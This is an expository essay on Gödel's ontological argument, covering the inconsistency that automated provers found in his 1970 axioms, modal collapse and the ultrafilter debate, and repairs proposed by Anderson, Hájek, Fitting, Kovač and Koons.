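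In his manuscript, Gödel derives Axiom 3 instead of assuming it. He takes as an axiom that the conjunction of two positive properties is positive, and a footnote extends this to "any number of summands". Being Godlike means having all the positive properties, so it is positive if the axiom covers infinite conjunctions. Benzmüller and Scott confirmed this derivation by computer. When they used only the axiom for two properties, their programs failed to prove that a Godlike being is possible. Scott shortened the proof by making the result an axiom.

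Axiom 4 expresses Gödel's remark that positivity does not depend on how the world happens to be. Ann may be honest in some worlds and not in others, but if honesty is positive in one world, it is positive in all of them. Similarly, being able to swim cannot be positive in a world of islands but not in a world of deserts. The manuscript also states that if a property is not positive, it is necessarily not positive. This follows from Axioms 1 and 4, because the property's negation is positive by Axiom 1 and therefore necessarily positive by Axiom 4.

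Definition 2 requires Ann's essence to imply everything that is true of her, including what she had for breakfast. Koons describes essence in Gödel's sense as something like a total individual concept. Philosophers usually use "essence" to mean the properties that a thing could not exist without, such as being human in Ann's case.

"Necessary existence" is equally unusual. An object x has it if something in every possible world has x's essence, though that thing need not be x. Since Ann's essence includes her breakfast, she would exist necessarily in this sense only if somebody just like her had the same breakfast in every possible world. Koons suggests that "contingency-free existence" would be a better name.

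### From a possible God to a necessary one

The proof first shows that a Godlike being is possible and then that it is necessary.

1. **Every positive property could have an instance.** Suppose that F were positive but that nothing could have it. Then at every world "everything that has F has H" would be true for any H whatsoever, because nothing there has F. By Axiom 2 every property would be positive, including ¬F. But Axiom 1 rules out that F and ¬F are both positive.
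2. **There could be a Godlike being.** Being Godlike is positive by Axiom 3, so it could have an instance by step 1.
3. **A Godlike being has only positive properties.** Suppose that a Godlike being had a property F that was not positive. By Axiom 1, ¬F would be positive. The being has every positive property, so it would both have F and lack it.
4. **Being Godlike is an essence of any Godlike being.** Let H be any property of a Godlike being. By step 3, H is positive, and by Axiom 4 it is positive at every accessible world. Whatever is Godlike at any of those worlds therefore has H. So being Godlike necessarily implies H, and since H could be any of the being's properties, being Godlike implies them all.
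5. **If there is a Godlike being, there is necessarily one.** A Godlike being has every positive property, so by Axiom 5 it exists necessarily. Each of its essences therefore necessarily has an instance. By step 4, being Godlike is one of those essences.
6. **There is necessarily a Godlike being.** Choose any world. By step 2, a Godlike being exists at some world accessible from it. By step 5, a Godlike being exists at every world accessible from that second world. The first world is among these if accessibility runs in both directions, so it contains a Godlike being. The same is true of every other world we might have chosen.

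Step 4 applies to every property of a Godlike being, even trivial ones, which is why the axioms also imply that every truth is necessary.

The axioms allow at most one Godlike being if being identical to a particular thing counts as a property. Suppose j is Godlike. As Koons points out, the property of being identical to j must be positive, because j has it and j has only positive properties. Any Godlike being would therefore have it too, and so be identical to j.

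Only the last step needs more than K, the weakest modal logic. S5 guarantees that accessibility runs in both directions, along with other things the proof never uses. Kanckos and Woltzenlogel Paleo's *Variants of Gödel's Ontological Proof in a Natural Deduction Calculus* gives a proof in the weaker logic KB, which requires only that accessibility run in both directions.

Benzmüller and Scott's countermodel shows what can happen without this condition. It has two worlds and one individual. Each world is accessible from itself, and the second is accessible from the first, but not the other way round. The individual exists only at the second world and is Godlike there. All the axioms are true, and a Godlike being is possible at the first world but does not exist there.

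Koons accepts the other axioms but thinks Axiom 5 makes the argument circular. Suppose that wisdom is positive but that there might have been nobody wise. If something exists necessarily in Gödel's sense, it has an essence that implies all its properties and has an instance at every world. Each of its properties therefore has an instance at every world, so it cannot be wise. Necessary existence thus implies not being wise. By Axioms 5 and 2, not being wise is positive, which contradicts Axiom 1. Given S5 and the assumption that everything has an essence, we can accept Axiom 5 only if we think every positive property, including being Godlike, necessarily has an instance.

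The premises of any valid argument imply its conclusion, so this alone would not be a fault. But thinking about what is morally or aesthetically good gives us no separate reason to believe Axiom 5. Someone who admires kindness but thinks the universe could have contained only rocks has to reject the axiom. Koons suspects that Gödel confused positive properties with properties he had defined by a positive-sounding condition. Having only properties that necessarily have instances sounds positive, but it can exclude wisdom and kindness.

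Koons suggests replacing Axiom 5 with the principle that if F is positive, then so is having F in every possible world. As Kanckos and Lethen show, Gödel used this principle in his earlier versions and dropped it by 1970. The principle is more appealing than Axiom 5, because if it is good to be wise, it seems good to be wise whatever happens. But as Koons admits, it has a similar weakness. If it is possible that nobody is wise, then nothing can be wise in every possible world, and an impossible property cannot be positive.

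### The contradiction in the 1970 manuscript

The manuscript defines F as an essence of x if F necessarily implies every property that x has. This definition omits the condition that x has F, and together with Gödel's other axioms it leads to a contradiction.

1. Nothing could be different from itself. Call being different from itself the empty property. At every world "everything that has the empty property is honest" is true, because nothing has the empty property. So the empty property necessarily implies honesty, and it implies every other property in the same way.
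2. The empty property is therefore an essence of everything, according to Gödel's definition. It is an essence of Ann, of the number seven and of God.
3. If something exists necessarily, all its essences necessarily have instances. The empty property is one of these essences, so something would have to be different from itself. Nothing, therefore, could exist necessarily.
4. By Axiom 5, necessary existence is positive, and every positive property could have an instance. So something could exist necessarily, which contradicts step 3.

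Mally's system had a problem because "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Gödel avoided that problem by requiring his implications to hold in every possible world. But "everything that has F has H" is still true in every world if nothing could have F. Both the proof that positive properties could have instances and the derivation of the contradiction depend on this.

The contradiction does not depend on S5. It also arises in K, which places no conditions on accessibility, but step 3 needs more care there. K allows worlds from which no world is accessible, not even the world itself. At such a dead end, every statement counts as necessary, even that something is different from itself, because no accessible world makes it false. Something at a dead end could therefore exist necessarily in Gödel's sense, and step 3 would fail.

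However, the axioms rule out dead ends, which are worlds from which no world is accessible. Necessary existence is positive at every world, so from every world there must be an accessible one where something exists necessarily. Step 3 therefore holds.

This argument assumes, as Benzmüller and Scott do, that the axioms are true at every world. If they only had to be true at the actual world, they would have a model in K, in which the only world accessible from the actual one has no worlds accessible from it. But Gödel could not have used this model, because his proof needs accessibility to be symmetric, so any world accessible from the actual world must have the actual world accessible from it.

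Scott's version removes the contradiction at step 2 by requiring that a thing have its essence. Nothing has the empty property, so it is no longer an essence of anything. No other contradiction remains, since Benzmüller and Scott's software found a model with one world and one individual. The model has only two properties, a positive one that the individual has and a non-positive one that it lacks. The individual has every positive property, so it is Godlike, and being Godlike is the same property as the positive one. That property is also the individual's essence, and it has an instance at the only world, so the individual exists necessarily. All five axioms are therefore true in this model.

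Benzmüller and Scott also found a repair that keeps Gödel's definition of essence. They changed the meaning of "necessarily implies" so that the empty property no longer implies anything. The axioms then have a model, but Axiom 2 becomes weaker because it uses the same notion. The short proof that positive properties could have instances no longer works, because it relied on an impossible property implying everything. The axioms stated up to that point have a model in which the empty property is positive and nothing is Godlike. Excluding this model requires adding the axiom that any conjunction of positive properties, including an infinite one, is positive. Automated provers can then prove again that a Godlike being is possible, although Benzmüller and Scott had not yet been able to check those proofs fully in their proof assistant. Scott's repair is simpler and keeps the original proof.

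### How the contradiction came to light

The contradiction emerged when Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo checked the proof by computer. In *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (2014), they used programs to derive the necessary existence of God from Scott's version of the premises. But when they gave Gödel's own axioms to a program called Leo-II in 2013, it derived a contradiction. They report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016) that they took a long time to understand and verify the derivation, which they reconstructed in the proof assistant Isabelle.

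The philosopher Robert Adams had come close to finding the inconsistency in his introduction to the manuscript in Gödel's *Collected Works*, published in 1995. As Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller note, he observed that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of every x, and that undesirable conclusions follow. This observation is step 2 of the argument above, and the remaining argument is short, but Adams did not write that the axioms were inconsistent. In a 2022 email discussion, the mathematician Timothy Chow called the inconsistency a "minor, fixable bug". Benzmüller (2022, in the thread *Odifreddi*) replied that as far as he knew, nobody had reported it before Leo-II found it.

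Chow is right that the error is easy to fix. But the manuscript as written proves nothing about God, because its axioms are inconsistent and so also entail that there is no God.

Scott had added the missing clause because it seemed natural, and he did not know that the axioms were inconsistent without it. Kanckos and Lethen point out that the clause occurs in Gödel's earlier notes. Its absence in 1970 may therefore have been a slip, although Benzmüller and Scott leave open whether Gödel omitted it on purpose.

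The clause can seem unnecessary because the definitions with and without it differ only about properties that nothing could have. Suppose that F necessarily implies every property that Ann has, but Ann does not have F. Then not having F is one of her properties, so F necessarily implies not having F, and nothing could have F.

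## Why Gödel's axioms make every truth necessary

Scott's repair made Gödel's axioms consistent, but they still entail modal collapse, the theorem that whatever is true is necessarily true. Sobel derived it in 1987 by adding only a few steps to the proof that God necessarily exists. His derivation relies on a way of turning any statement into a property.

### Sobel's derivation

Let Q be any true statement, such as that it is raining in Vienna. Then everything has the property of being such that it is raining in Vienna, including Ann, the number seven and any Godlike being. This property has nothing to do with what its bearers are like, but it is easy to define. Koons writes it as the property of being an x for which "Q, and x is identical to x" is true. Everything has it at the worlds where Q is true, and nothing has it at the others.

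Sobel's argument starts from two results of Gödel's proof of God's existence: every world contains a Godlike being, and being Godlike is an essence of any such being.

1. There is a Godlike being. Call it j.
2. Q is true, so j has the property of being such that Q.
3. Being Godlike is an essence of j, so it necessarily implies every property that j has. At every accessible world, whatever is Godlike is therefore such that Q.
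4. Every accessible world contains a Godlike being. Something at each of these worlds is therefore such that Q, which means that Q is true there.
5. Q is true at every accessible world, so Q is necessary.

The argument works for negations too. If it is not snowing in Vienna, then it is necessarily not snowing there, so snow is impossible. In general, every false statement is impossible, which means that every possible statement is true.

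Replacing S5 with the weaker logic KB does not prevent the collapse, as Kovač (2012) shows in *Modal Collapse in Gödel's Ontological Proof*. He also proves that the property *being such that Q* is positive if and only if Q is true. This follows because a Godlike being has all the positive properties and no others, and it has the property *being such that Q* exactly when Q is true. So if somebody committed a murder in Vienna last night, *being such that somebody committed that murder* is a positive property. For properties of this kind, being positive is equivalent to Q's being true, much as "ought to be" is equivalent to "is" in Mally's system.

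### What the collapse rules out

A truth is contingent if it might have been false. It seems contingent that Ann missed her bus this morning, since she could have left home earlier. If the collapse holds, no truths are contingent, and she could not have caught the bus. Koons, who accepts most of Gödel's axioms, calls this result a disaster, whatever Gödel thought of it.

In models of the axioms, the collapse cuts the worlds off from each other. Take any world, and consider a proposition that is true there and nowhere else. By the collapse it is necessary there, so no other world is accessible from that one. In S5 each world is accessible from itself, so "necessarily" and "possibly" then add nothing to a sentence, and erasing them never changes whether it is true. (This assumes that the collapse covers every set of worlds, including sets that no sentence of the language describes.)

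God's necessary existence also becomes unremarkable. Suppose that F is an essence of some stone. The stone has F, so it is true that something has F, and by the collapse this is necessarily true. The stone therefore has "necessary existence" in Gödel's sense. The same reasoning applies to Ann and everything else, so everything has this property, which Axiom 5 makes positive.

Comparisons between possible worlds also become trivial. Leibniz held that God created the best of all possible worlds, but if only one world is possible, it is both the best and the worst.

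If free will requires that a person could have acted otherwise, the collapse implies that nobody has it. Kovač writes that the collapse seems to deny freedom and imply determinism, and this worry has led several philosophers to change the axioms. Gödel may have had a less demanding notion of freedom. In a conversation with the mathematician Rudy Rucker, which Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller quote, he saw no contradiction between having free will and knowing in advance exactly what one will do, because nobody deliberately does the opposite of what they want. This is a good reply to worries about prediction. A friend may be able to predict that Ann will order coffee even though she could order tea, whereas the collapse implies that she could not order tea.

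Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller argue that determinism excludes free will only if the range of possibilities is limited. On their interpretation, Gödel thought of reality as absolutely infinite, containing all times and all possibilities, so the determinism that follows from his axioms leaves room for freedom. But the size of reality does not seem to make this difference, because Sobel's derivation works in models of any size. If Ann tells a lie in an infinite world, the collapse still implies that she could not have told the truth.

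### Whether the ultrafilter is responsible

Sobel's derivation uses almost the whole system, so we cannot tell from it which part is responsible. One candidate is the structure that the axioms give to the positive properties. Each world contains a Godlike being, and the properties that are positive there are exactly the ones this being has there. Their extensions are therefore the sets that contain it, and these sets form a principal ultrafilter. In *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019), Benzmüller and David Fuenmayor call Gödel's positive properties a "modal ultrafilter", meaning that they meet the ultrafilter conditions separately at each world. Benzmüller reports in *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer* (2020) that automated provers quickly proved this, and that this gave him the idea of taking it as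 an axiom.

In *Gödel's Ontological Proof and Its Consistency Consequences* (2026), Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Thiago Gomes attribute the collapse to this structure. Benzmüller quotes their claim that the collapse is "an intrinsic feature" of every argument in which the positive properties form an ultrafilter and God is its generator, the individual that belongs to every set in the ultrafilter. He notes that elsewhere they write only that the collapse may reflect something deeper in the conditions on positivity. They also think the ultrafilter lets us analyse the deep structure of the argument without "necessarily" and "possibly".

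If the strong claim were right, there would be little point in adjusting Gödel's other axioms. Anyone who thought that the positive properties were exactly those of one perfect being would have to conclude that nothing could have been otherwise. Benzmüller replied in August 2026 with a countermodel.

### A rainy world and a dry world

The countermodel has two worlds and one individual, e, which exists at both. Each world is accessible from itself and from the other, as S5 permits. We stipulate that an atom q, a simple statement meaning that it is raining, is true at one world and false at the other, so there is a rainy world and a dry world. The positive properties at each world are the ones that e has there.

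Since e either has or lacks a property at each of the two worlds, there are only four properties.

| Property | Does e have it at the dry world? | Does e have it at the rainy world? |
|---|---|---|
| Being identical to oneself | yes | yes |
| Being such that it is raining | no | yes |
| Being such that it is not raining | yes | no |
| Being different from oneself | no | no |

A property is positive at a world exactly when e has it there, so the table also shows which properties are positive at each world. The positive properties at each world form an ultrafilter. The property that everything has is positive, and the one that nothing has is not. If e has a property, it also has any property whose extension at that world includes the first property's extension. If e has two properties, it has their conjunction. For every property, e has either that property or its negation, but not both.

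The individual e is Godlike at both worlds, because it has every property that is positive there. Nothing else exists, so e is the only Godlike being and generates the ultrafilter at both worlds. The model has everything that Odifreddi and Gomes mention, but the collapse fails. The dry world is accessible from the rainy world, so at the rainy world it is raining but not necessarily raining.

Scott's first three axioms are true in this model, but Axioms 4 and 5 are false. Axiom 4 requires a positive property to be necessarily positive, whereas being such that it is raining is positive only at the rainy world. Axiom 5 fails because e lacks what Gödel calls necessary existence. At the rainy world, e's essence is being such that it is raining, because that property necessarily implies both of the properties e has there. Nothing at the dry world has that essence. Although e exists at every world,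 its properties vary from world to world, which Gödel's notion of necessary existence does not allow.

The model therefore refutes only the general claim about ultrafilters. It is not an objection to Sobel's theorem, which concerns all five axioms, and Benzmüller does not offer it as one. He also shows that God's necessary existence does not depend on the two axioms that fail in the model. Suppose that the positive properties form an ultrafilter at each world and that any conjunction of positive properties, even an infinite one, is positive. Being Godlike is such a conjunction, so it is positive. If some world contained nothing Godlike, being Godlike would have the same extension there as the empty property. The empty property would then be positive too, which the ultrafilter conditions rule out. So every world contains a Godlike being. This argument does not imply that every truth is necessary.

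### Why rigidity produces the collapse

The model lacks rigidity, the condition in Axiom 4 that every positive property is necessarily positive. Benzmüller proves that if the positive properties form an ultrafilter at each world, then every truth is necessary if and only if rigidity holds. He needs no other axioms about positivity and no assumptions about which worlds are accessible from which.

The collapse implies rigidity. If every truth is necessary and F is positive, then F is necessarily positive.

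For the other direction, suppose that positive properties are necessarily positive, and let Q be any statement.

1. At a world where Q is false, being such that Q is not positive. Nothing has this property there, so its extension is empty. If it were positive, the empty property would be positive too, and the ultrafilter conditions rule that out.
2. At a world where Q is true, being such that Q is positive. Everything has this property there, so its extension is the set of everything, which belongs to every ultrafilter.
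3. Suppose that Q is true at some world. By step 2, being such that Q is positive there. By rigidity, it is positive at every accessible world. By step 1, Q is not false at any of those worlds, so Q is necessary.

Benzmüller's version of step 2 uses the condition that, of any property and its negation, one is positive. The argument above does not need this condition, so the equivalence holds even if the positive properties form only a filter at each world. This strengthens his case, because the collapse does not depend on the condition that distinguishes an ultrafilter from other filters.

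The proof also shows that Axiom 4 is stronger than it seems. Koons calls it unexceptionable, and it is for honesty, but by steps 1 and 2 the property of being such that it is raining is positive in exactly the possible worlds where it rains. Axiom 4 can therefore hold for this property only if the weather could not have been different.

Rigidity alone does not produce the collapse. Suppose we keep the two worlds and the individual e, but let a property be positive at both worlds if e has it at the dry world. Positivity is now rigid, and Scott's first four axioms are all true. The collapse fails again, because it still rains at only one of the worlds. Being such that it is not raining is positive at the rainy world although nothing there has it, so the positive properties do not form an ultrafilter there, and nothing there is Godlike. Axiom 5 excludes this model. It and the other axioms together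 guarantee a Godlike being at every world, which makes the positive properties an ultrafilter at every world, and Axiom 4 then yields the collapse.

The equivalence also depends on what counts as a property. Benzmüller points out that in Kovač's 2003 system, positivity is rigid but there is no general collapse, because the system does not let us form properties such as being such that Q. Sobel's derivation and the proof above both need such properties, so neither works in that system.

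On one reading, Odifreddi and Gomes are right. Mathematicians who speak of "the ultrafilter of positive properties" would normally mean a single family. If that family must be the same at every world, positivity is rigid by definition, and the collapse follows by the proof above. Benzmüller concludes that on this reading the two sides disagree only about whether rigidity is part of the ultrafilter structure. He adds that the reading works only if positivity applies to intensions, since Melvin Fitting's version of the argument has a rigid ultrafilter of extensions and no collapse. He also notes that we cannot state the collapse if we remove "necessarily" and "possibly" from the theory, as Odifreddi and Gomes propose.

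It seems better to treat rigidity as a separate condition, as Gödel did, so that we can ask whether we believe it, and of which properties. If we make it part of the definition of "ultrafilter", the collapse looks like a consequence of perfection, and we can easily overlook the option of giving up rigidity and keeping the rest.

### Whether Gödel wanted the collapse

Sobel presented the collapse as an objection to Gödel's argument, but Kovač argues that Gödel most probably intended it. His main evidence is a note in which Gödel compares two starting points for a proof of God's existence. One is that if a property is positive, then having it necessarily is positive too. The other is that if x has a property, x has it necessarily. Gödel writes that the second principle makes it easy to prove that "for every compatible system of properties there is a thing". Presumably, this is because if some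 properties are compatible, something could have them all, and under the second principle whatever could be the case is the case. Gödel calls this approach "der schlechte Weg", the bad way. He thinks the second principle should instead follow from the existence of God.

This is strong evidence. Gödel had formulated the principle behind the collapse. He objected to using it as a premise but wanted it as a conclusion. In another note he wrote that "the positive and the true sentences are the same, for different reasons", which closely resembles the theorem that Q is true if and only if being such that Q is a positive property.

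Kovač also thinks the collapse fits Gödel's other views. Gödel discovered that Einstein's theory of gravity allows rotating universes in which one could travel into the past, and he concluded that time does not objectively pass. Kovač infers that, for Gödel, no possibility remains to be realised. The parallel is suggestive, but one can deny that time passes and still think that history as a whole might have been different. Gödel also told the philosopher Hao Wang that there are many unrealised possibilities in this world, which seems to conflict with the collapse. According to Kovač, such remarks describe only a fragment of reality, while the collapse holds for the whole.

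Other scholars have cautiously moved towards this interpretation. Sobel conceded in a 2004 letter to Kovač that Gödel "was easy" with the collapse, at least in 1956, and in 2006 he wrote that there was strong evidence that Gödel welcomed it. Adams, who seems to have been the first to quote from the note about the bad way, thought in 1995 that the claim about compatible properties looked strongly necessitarian, meaning that it implied things could not be otherwise, but he did not find its interpretation obvious.

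A defender of Gödel might try to avoid the collapse by denying that being such that Q is a property. Gödel would probably not have done this. Koons notes that Gödel endorsed a general principle for forming properties in his 1944 essay on Bertrand Russell's logic, although not in connection with God. Kovač and Świętorzecka (2015), in *Gödel's "Slingshot" Argument and His Onto-Theological System*, link the collapse to an argument in the same essay. Gödel rewrites "a has F" as "a is the thing that has F and is identical to a". He then assumes that a description stands for the thing it describes, and that what a sentence signifies depends only on what its parts signify. He concludes that all true sentences signify the same thing. If so, and if a sentence's necessity depends only on what it signifies, then a single necessary truth makes every truth necessary. The essay shows that Gödel knew this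 kind of reasoning, but he was discussing a conclusion of Frege's that he called puzzling, so it doesn't show that he welcomed the result.

If Gödel did want the collapse, his axioms express his own view correctly in this respect, but that gives nobody else a reason to believe that Ann could not have caught her bus. Kovač tries to make the view more attractive by describing the collapse as a "rise" of modalities to the perfect being, in which every possibility is realised and reality is therefore as full as it could be. But the theorem doesn't imply that reality is full, because it would also hold if hardly anything were ever possible. The model that Benzmüller and Scott used to show that Scott's axioms are consistent has one world with one individual in it, and every possibility is realised there too.

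Kovač also proposes a different reading of "necessarily". In justification logic, which replaces "necessarily" with explicit reasons, we can read the collapse as Leibniz's principle that every truth has a sufficient reason. This is much easier to accept, because there may be a reason why Ann missed her bus even if she could have caught it. But the theorem that God necessarily exists then means only that there is a reason why God exists, just as there is a reason why Ann exists.

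## Repairs that avoid the collapse and what each gives up

Sobel derives the collapse by treating "being such that it is raining" as a property of God, which God's essence must then imply. Philosophers who want to keep God's necessary existence without making the rain necessary have changed which properties count as positive, what an essence has to imply, or what counts as a property.

### Anderson's neutral properties

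In 1990 C. Anthony Anderson dropped half of Axiom 1. He kept the principle that if a property is positive, its negation is not, but he no longer required one of the two to be positive. Having an even number of hairs and not having an even number can therefore both be neutral.

*Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* reports that this change on its own breaks Gödel's proof. Gödel needed the missing half to show that a Godlike being has only positive properties. Without it, such a being might also have neutral properties. Being Godlike does not imply those properties, so it might not be the being's essence. Anderson therefore changed two definitions as well.

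- **Godlike:** x is Godlike if and only if the properties that x has necessarily are exactly the positive ones.
- **Essence:** F is an essence of x if and only if the properties that F necessarily implies are exactly the ones that x has necessarily.

The new definition of essence is closer to what philosophers usually mean by the word. Ann's breakfast is no longer part of her essence, because she could have eaten something else.

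The derivation of the collapse now fails where it appeals to God's essence. God has the property of being such that it is raining, but being Godlike implies only the properties that God has necessarily. To show that God has this property necessarily, we would first have to show that it is necessarily raining.

The collapse does not follow from Anderson's axioms, as we can confirm by returning to the model with the rainy world, the dry world and the individual e. Let a property be positive, at both worlds, exactly when e has it at both. Of the four properties, only being identical to oneself is then positive, while being such that it is raining and being such that it is not raining are neutral. All of Anderson's axioms are true and e is Godlike at both worlds, but it rains at only one.

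Anderson's new definition of Godlike allows several Godlike beings only if being identical to a particular thing doesn't count as a property. If it does count, it is one of that thing's necessary properties, and the earlier argument for a single Godlike being still works. This qualifies the objection in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta 2019) that the definition allows several Godlike beings that differ only in neutral properties.

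The new definition also makes Axiom 3, that being Godlike is positive, a much stronger assumption. A Godlike being has every positive property necessarily, so by Axiom 3 it is necessarily Godlike. If such a being is possible and accessibility is symmetric, it is therefore also Godlike in the actual world. This argument uses neither Axiom 4 (rigidity) nor Axiom 5 (necessary existence).

### Hájek and the redundant axioms

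Logicians argued for years about whether Axioms 4 and 5 are needed. Benzmüller and colleagues trace the dispute to Roberto Magari, who claimed that Gödel's conclusion follows without them. Petr Hájek found that Magari had relied on unstated assumptions. But he also claimed that in Anderson's version both axioms follow from the others.

Anderson and Michael Gettings replied that this holds only if the same individuals exist at every world, which Anderson had not intended. The short argument above shows that a possible Godlike being is Godlike here too, but that being might exist only at some other world. Hájek apparently accepted the reply, since he later used both axioms in his own system.

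He did not need to do so. Benzmüller and colleagues used automated provers and found that Axioms 4 and 5 are redundant in Anderson's version, whether or not the same individuals exist at every world. Under Axiom 2, any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive. If "everything that has F" covers only existing things, then every positive property F trivially implies existence. Existence is therefore positive, and a Godlike being has it necessarily.

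Anderson had also remarked that only the definition of essence and the conclusion need to be about existing things, while the rest can be about all possible individuals. On that reading Axiom 2 no longer makes existence positive, and the programs found a countermodel to God's existence. For example, the axioms are true if there is just one world and its only individual is Godlike but does not exist.

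Hájek's own system replaces Axiom 2 and what Anderson kept of Axiom 1 with a single, weaker axiom: if F is positive and necessarily implies H, then the negation of H is not positive. H itself no longer has to be positive. This removes an odd result of Gödel's axioms, that if honesty is positive, so is "honest or cruel". Hájek keeps Anderson's definition of essence, so the proof of the collapse fails at the same step as before. A being is now Godlike if its necessary properties are exactly those that some positive property necessarily implies.

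Under the weaker axiom, a property implied by a positive property need not be positive. In a second version, Hájek returned to Anderson's definition of Godlike and assumed that being both Godlike and existent is positive. It doesn't follow that being Godlike is positive, and the programs found a countermodel. Hájek treated this version as a step towards a third, which has separate notions for positive properties and for properties that a positive property implies. None of the three versions implies the collapse. In all three, God's necessary existence follows without Axioms 4 and 5, which Hájek had claimed only for the second.

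### Fitting's positive sets

The logician Melvin Fitting left Scott's axioms largely as they were but changed what "positive" applies to. In his version, it applies to extensions, which are fixed sets of individuals, and a being is Godlike if it belongs to every positive set.

When it is raining, everything has the property of being such that it is raining, so its extension is the set of everything. God belongs to that set, and being Godlike necessarily implies belonging to it. But the set has the same members in a world without rain, so belonging to it there does not require rain. Sobel's derivation therefore fails at its last step, which infers that it is raining from the fact that God has the property.

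Fitting's positivity cannot distinguish between properties that happen to have the same bearers, such as being the tallest and being the most honest person in the room when one person is both. Kirchner and colleagues give another example of how far it is from the ordinary notion. We ordinarily think of honesty as a good property that a person could have had or lacked. In Fitting's system only rigid properties can be positive, so if honesty is positive, no honest person could have been dishonest.

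The change also makes the argument for God's existence look more circular. Axioms 1 and 2 imply that no positive set is empty, because the empty set is empty at every world. Axiom 3 is now the assumption that Fitting's set of Godlike beings is positive. If the same individuals exist at every world, these three axioms immediately imply that there is a Godlike being, again without Axioms 4 and 5. Someone who is unsure whether God exists therefore has just as much reason to be unsure whether this set is positive. Gödel's version of Axiom 3 doesn't immediately imply that a Godlike being exists, because a concept can be positive at a world where nothing falls under it.

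### Fewer properties

Kovač and Koons keep Gödel's axioms but apply them to fewer properties. Neither counts being such that it is raining as a property, which blocks Sobel's derivation of the collapse because it relies on properties of that kind.

In Kovač's 2003 system, as Benzmüller describes it, a formula about x defines a property only if no part of it is a complete sentence on its own. "x is identical to x, and it is raining" does not define a property, because "it is raining" is a complete sentence.

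The rule is both too strict and too lenient. In a language that can talk about knowledge, it would exclude "x knows that it is raining", although a theist may well want to say that God has this property. But it allows "x created Ann", because that contains no complete sentence. So although the rule makes the weather contingent again, if God created Ann, then being Godlike necessarily implies having created Ann, and something created her at every world.

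Koons restricts properties to intrinsic ones, which a thing has because of its internal constitution and not its relations to other things. Having created Ann is not an intrinsic property, so the restriction removes this problem. He argues that Gödel's proof works for intrinsic properties as long as their negations and conjunctions are intrinsic too. Since this repair leaves every axiom in place, he regards Anderson's changes as "entirely unnecessary".

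It still follows that God has all of his intrinsic properties necessarily. Koons notes that this fits the scholastic tradition, which holds that nothing intrinsic to God could have been different. But it is hard to see how such a God could know about contingent events. Koons mentions the victims of the South Asian tsunami. God would have to know about their suffering and yet be intrinsically the same as if the tsunami had never happened. The scholastic answer is that God's knowledge of a contingent fact is not really distinct from the fact itself. Koons concedes that this is counterintuitive, but he thinks this is an objection to scholastic theology rather than to the ontological argument.

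His restriction also blocks the proof that there is only one God, because being identical to a particular thing is not an intrinsic property. Koons suggests replacing that proof with other arguments, such as that two beings could not both be omnipotent, and adds that Christians who believe in the Trinity might prefer not to have too strict a proof.

Koons offers a second restriction, to natural kinds, for readers who dislike an unchangeable God. God would then necessarily belong to whatever kinds he belongs to, which is not surprising. But the proof requires the negation of a natural kind to also be a natural kind. Not being a tiger, for example, is not a plausible kind, even though being a tiger is, because it would group together stones, numbers and violins.

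### Whether the repaired God is smaller

Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller object that Anderson's and Fitting's repairs lose something essential to Gödel's idea of God. Gödel meant God to be a maximum, but they argue that the repairs reduce the positive properties, so that in some models there is only a "smaller" God.

We call a property *positive by extension* at a world if the rigid property with the same bearers is positive there. In the version of the rainy world that satisfies Anderson's axioms, being such that it is raining is neutral. But when it rains, this property has the same bearers as being identical to oneself, which is positive, so it is positive by extension. The positive properties are the same as those positive by extension in Scott's version, but they can differ in Anderson's, where only the properties that are positive by extension are sure to form an ultrafilter at each world.

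| Version | "Positive" applies to | Is positivity an ultrafilter? | Is positivity by extension an ultrafilter? | Does the collapse follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | intensions | yes | yes | yes |
| Anderson | intensions | no | yes | no |
| Fitting | extensions | yes | yes | no |

In his August 2026 reply to Odifreddi and Gomes, Benzmüller also answered their claim that any repair must make the ultrafilter non-principal and so give up God's maximality. He found that in all three versions, Godlikeness generates the ultrafilter of properties that are positive by extension. A property belongs to this ultrafilter at a world exactly when every Godlike being in that world has it. Avoiding the collapse therefore doesn't require giving up a principal ultrafilter.

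This finding is compatible with what he and Mühlenbeck had written earlier that year. Anderson's axioms can make fewer properties positive, but a Godlike being still has all the positive ones. In the example, God is no less great for having fewer positive properties, because the property that Anderson doesn't count as a perfection only concerns the weather. Whenever it rains, the individual e still has the property of being such that it is raining.

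Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller also argue that two limited worlds are necessarily less than a single, absolutely infinite one. But adding a world to a model adds a way things could have been without removing anything that exists at the other worlds, so it gives no reason to think that a God who exists at every world is limited.

Their worry is more serious for repairs that exclude real perfections. Benzmüller himself points out that a God who is maximal in his sense has every property the chosen axioms make positive, but may not be the greatest conceivable being. If being identical to oneself were the only positive property, even a stone would be Godlike by Gödel's definition. Koons's restriction is more open to this charge than Anderson's neutral properties. Being a loyal friend seems good, but it is not intrinsic because it takes two people.

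### Better axioms and patches

All of these repairs block the collapse, so blocking it cannot show which repair gives the best account of "positive". A more useful test is whether someone who had never heard of the collapse would have a reason to make the change.

Anderson's neutral properties pass this test. The hair example is a good objection to Axiom 1 regardless of what follows from the axiom, and Gödel had noted that he could do without half of it. Anderson also suggested a definition that explains why some properties are neutral. It takes "defective" as the basic notion and counts a property as positive if anything that lacks it is necessarily defective and something could have it without being defective. Neither having nor lacking an even number of hairs is a defect, so neither the property nor its negation is positive.

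Under this definition, several axioms become theorems, as Benzmüller and colleagues confirmed by computer. A property and its negation cannot both be positive, because lacking the property would then make a thing defective, yet something could lack it without being defective. Axiom 2 also follows. If F is positive and implies H, then anything that lacks H also lacks F and is therefore defective, and something could have F, and so H, without being defective, so H is positive too. Axiom 4 follows given some assumptions about accessibility. "Defective" is as undefined as "positive" was, but the definition at least connects three axioms to a single idea about value.

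Frode Bjørdal's version derives about as much by taking "Godlike" as basic and defining a positive property as one that every Godlike being necessarily has. This is economical, but less helpful for explaining "positive", because we would have to know what God is like before we could find out whether kindness is positive. Gödel had wanted to explain God in terms of positive properties.

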